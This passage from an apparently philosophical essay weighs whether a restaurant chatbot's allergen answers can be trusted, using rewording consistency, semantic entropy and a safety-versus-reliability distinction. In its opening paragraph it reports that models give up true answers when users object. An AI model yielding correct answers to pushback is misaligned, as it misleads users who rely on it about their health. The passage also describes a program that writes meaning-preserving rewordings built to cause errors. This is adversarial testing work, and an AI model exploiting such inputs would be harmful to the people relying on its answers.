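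These results weaken one of Pritchard's inferences. If models also give up true answers when a user objects, their readiness to admit an error is weak evidence of why they made it. But the results support his broader claim that the answers are fragile, at least for the models tested.

An objection is a fair test only if it adds almost no evidence. A user who claims to know something may well know it, so a slight loss of confidence can be reasonable. If Tess says she saw the chef grinding almonds, the chatbot should change its answer.

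### What a stable answer leaves open

*Decomposed Prompting* found that getting the same answer to a question asked in different ways was a strong sign of accuracy. How much Tess can learn from such agreement depends on how often wrong answers also stay the same. Suppose the chatbot's "no nuts" answers are true 75 per cent of the time, just below her threshold, and she asks about each dish in five wordings. Among 100 such answers, 60 of the 75 true ones and 10 of the 25 false ones are stable, meaning they stay the same in all five. Then 60 of the 70 stable answers are true, or about 86 per cent, which is high enough for her to eat the dish. If 20 of the 25 false answers are stable, the figure is still 75 per cent, so the extra questions have not helped her. Ben could act on a stable answer only if fewer than about 1 in 4,000 false answers were stable.

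False answers can be very stable. When GPT-4.1-Mini got a SimpleQA question right as first written, its result varied across wordings 44 per cent of the time, but when it didn't, the result varied only 23 per cent of the time. (This counts two different wrong answers as the same result, and a user would notice the difference between them.)

Testing a few rewordings also misses most of the ways people might ask. If 5 per cent of customers' wordings lead to a wrong answer, ten wordings chosen at random will all get the right answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program that writes rewordings designed to cause errors without changing the meaning. Its developers trained it against one small model, but its rewordings also caused errors in larger models, including some that usually handled a single rewording well. Such a search can find failures that a random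 sample misses, but it doesn't show how often a customer would run into them.

Rewording the question also leaves the kitchen unchanged. If the chef adds almonds that aren't on the recipe card, a chatbot that relies on the card will give the same false answer however the question is worded, so the semantic entropy will be 0. Ben still has to think about what could change in the kitchen, as he did with the waiter.

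Finally, a chatbot that answered "no nuts" about every dish would pass all four tests. Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a believer who is safe from error, and argues that we want the second, someone who can get the right answer whatever it is. If a dish could not easily have contained nuts, this chatbot's answer would be safely true. But the chatbot would never warn Ben about a dish that contained nuts. The restaurant should also give the chatbot a card that lists almonds and check that its answer changes.
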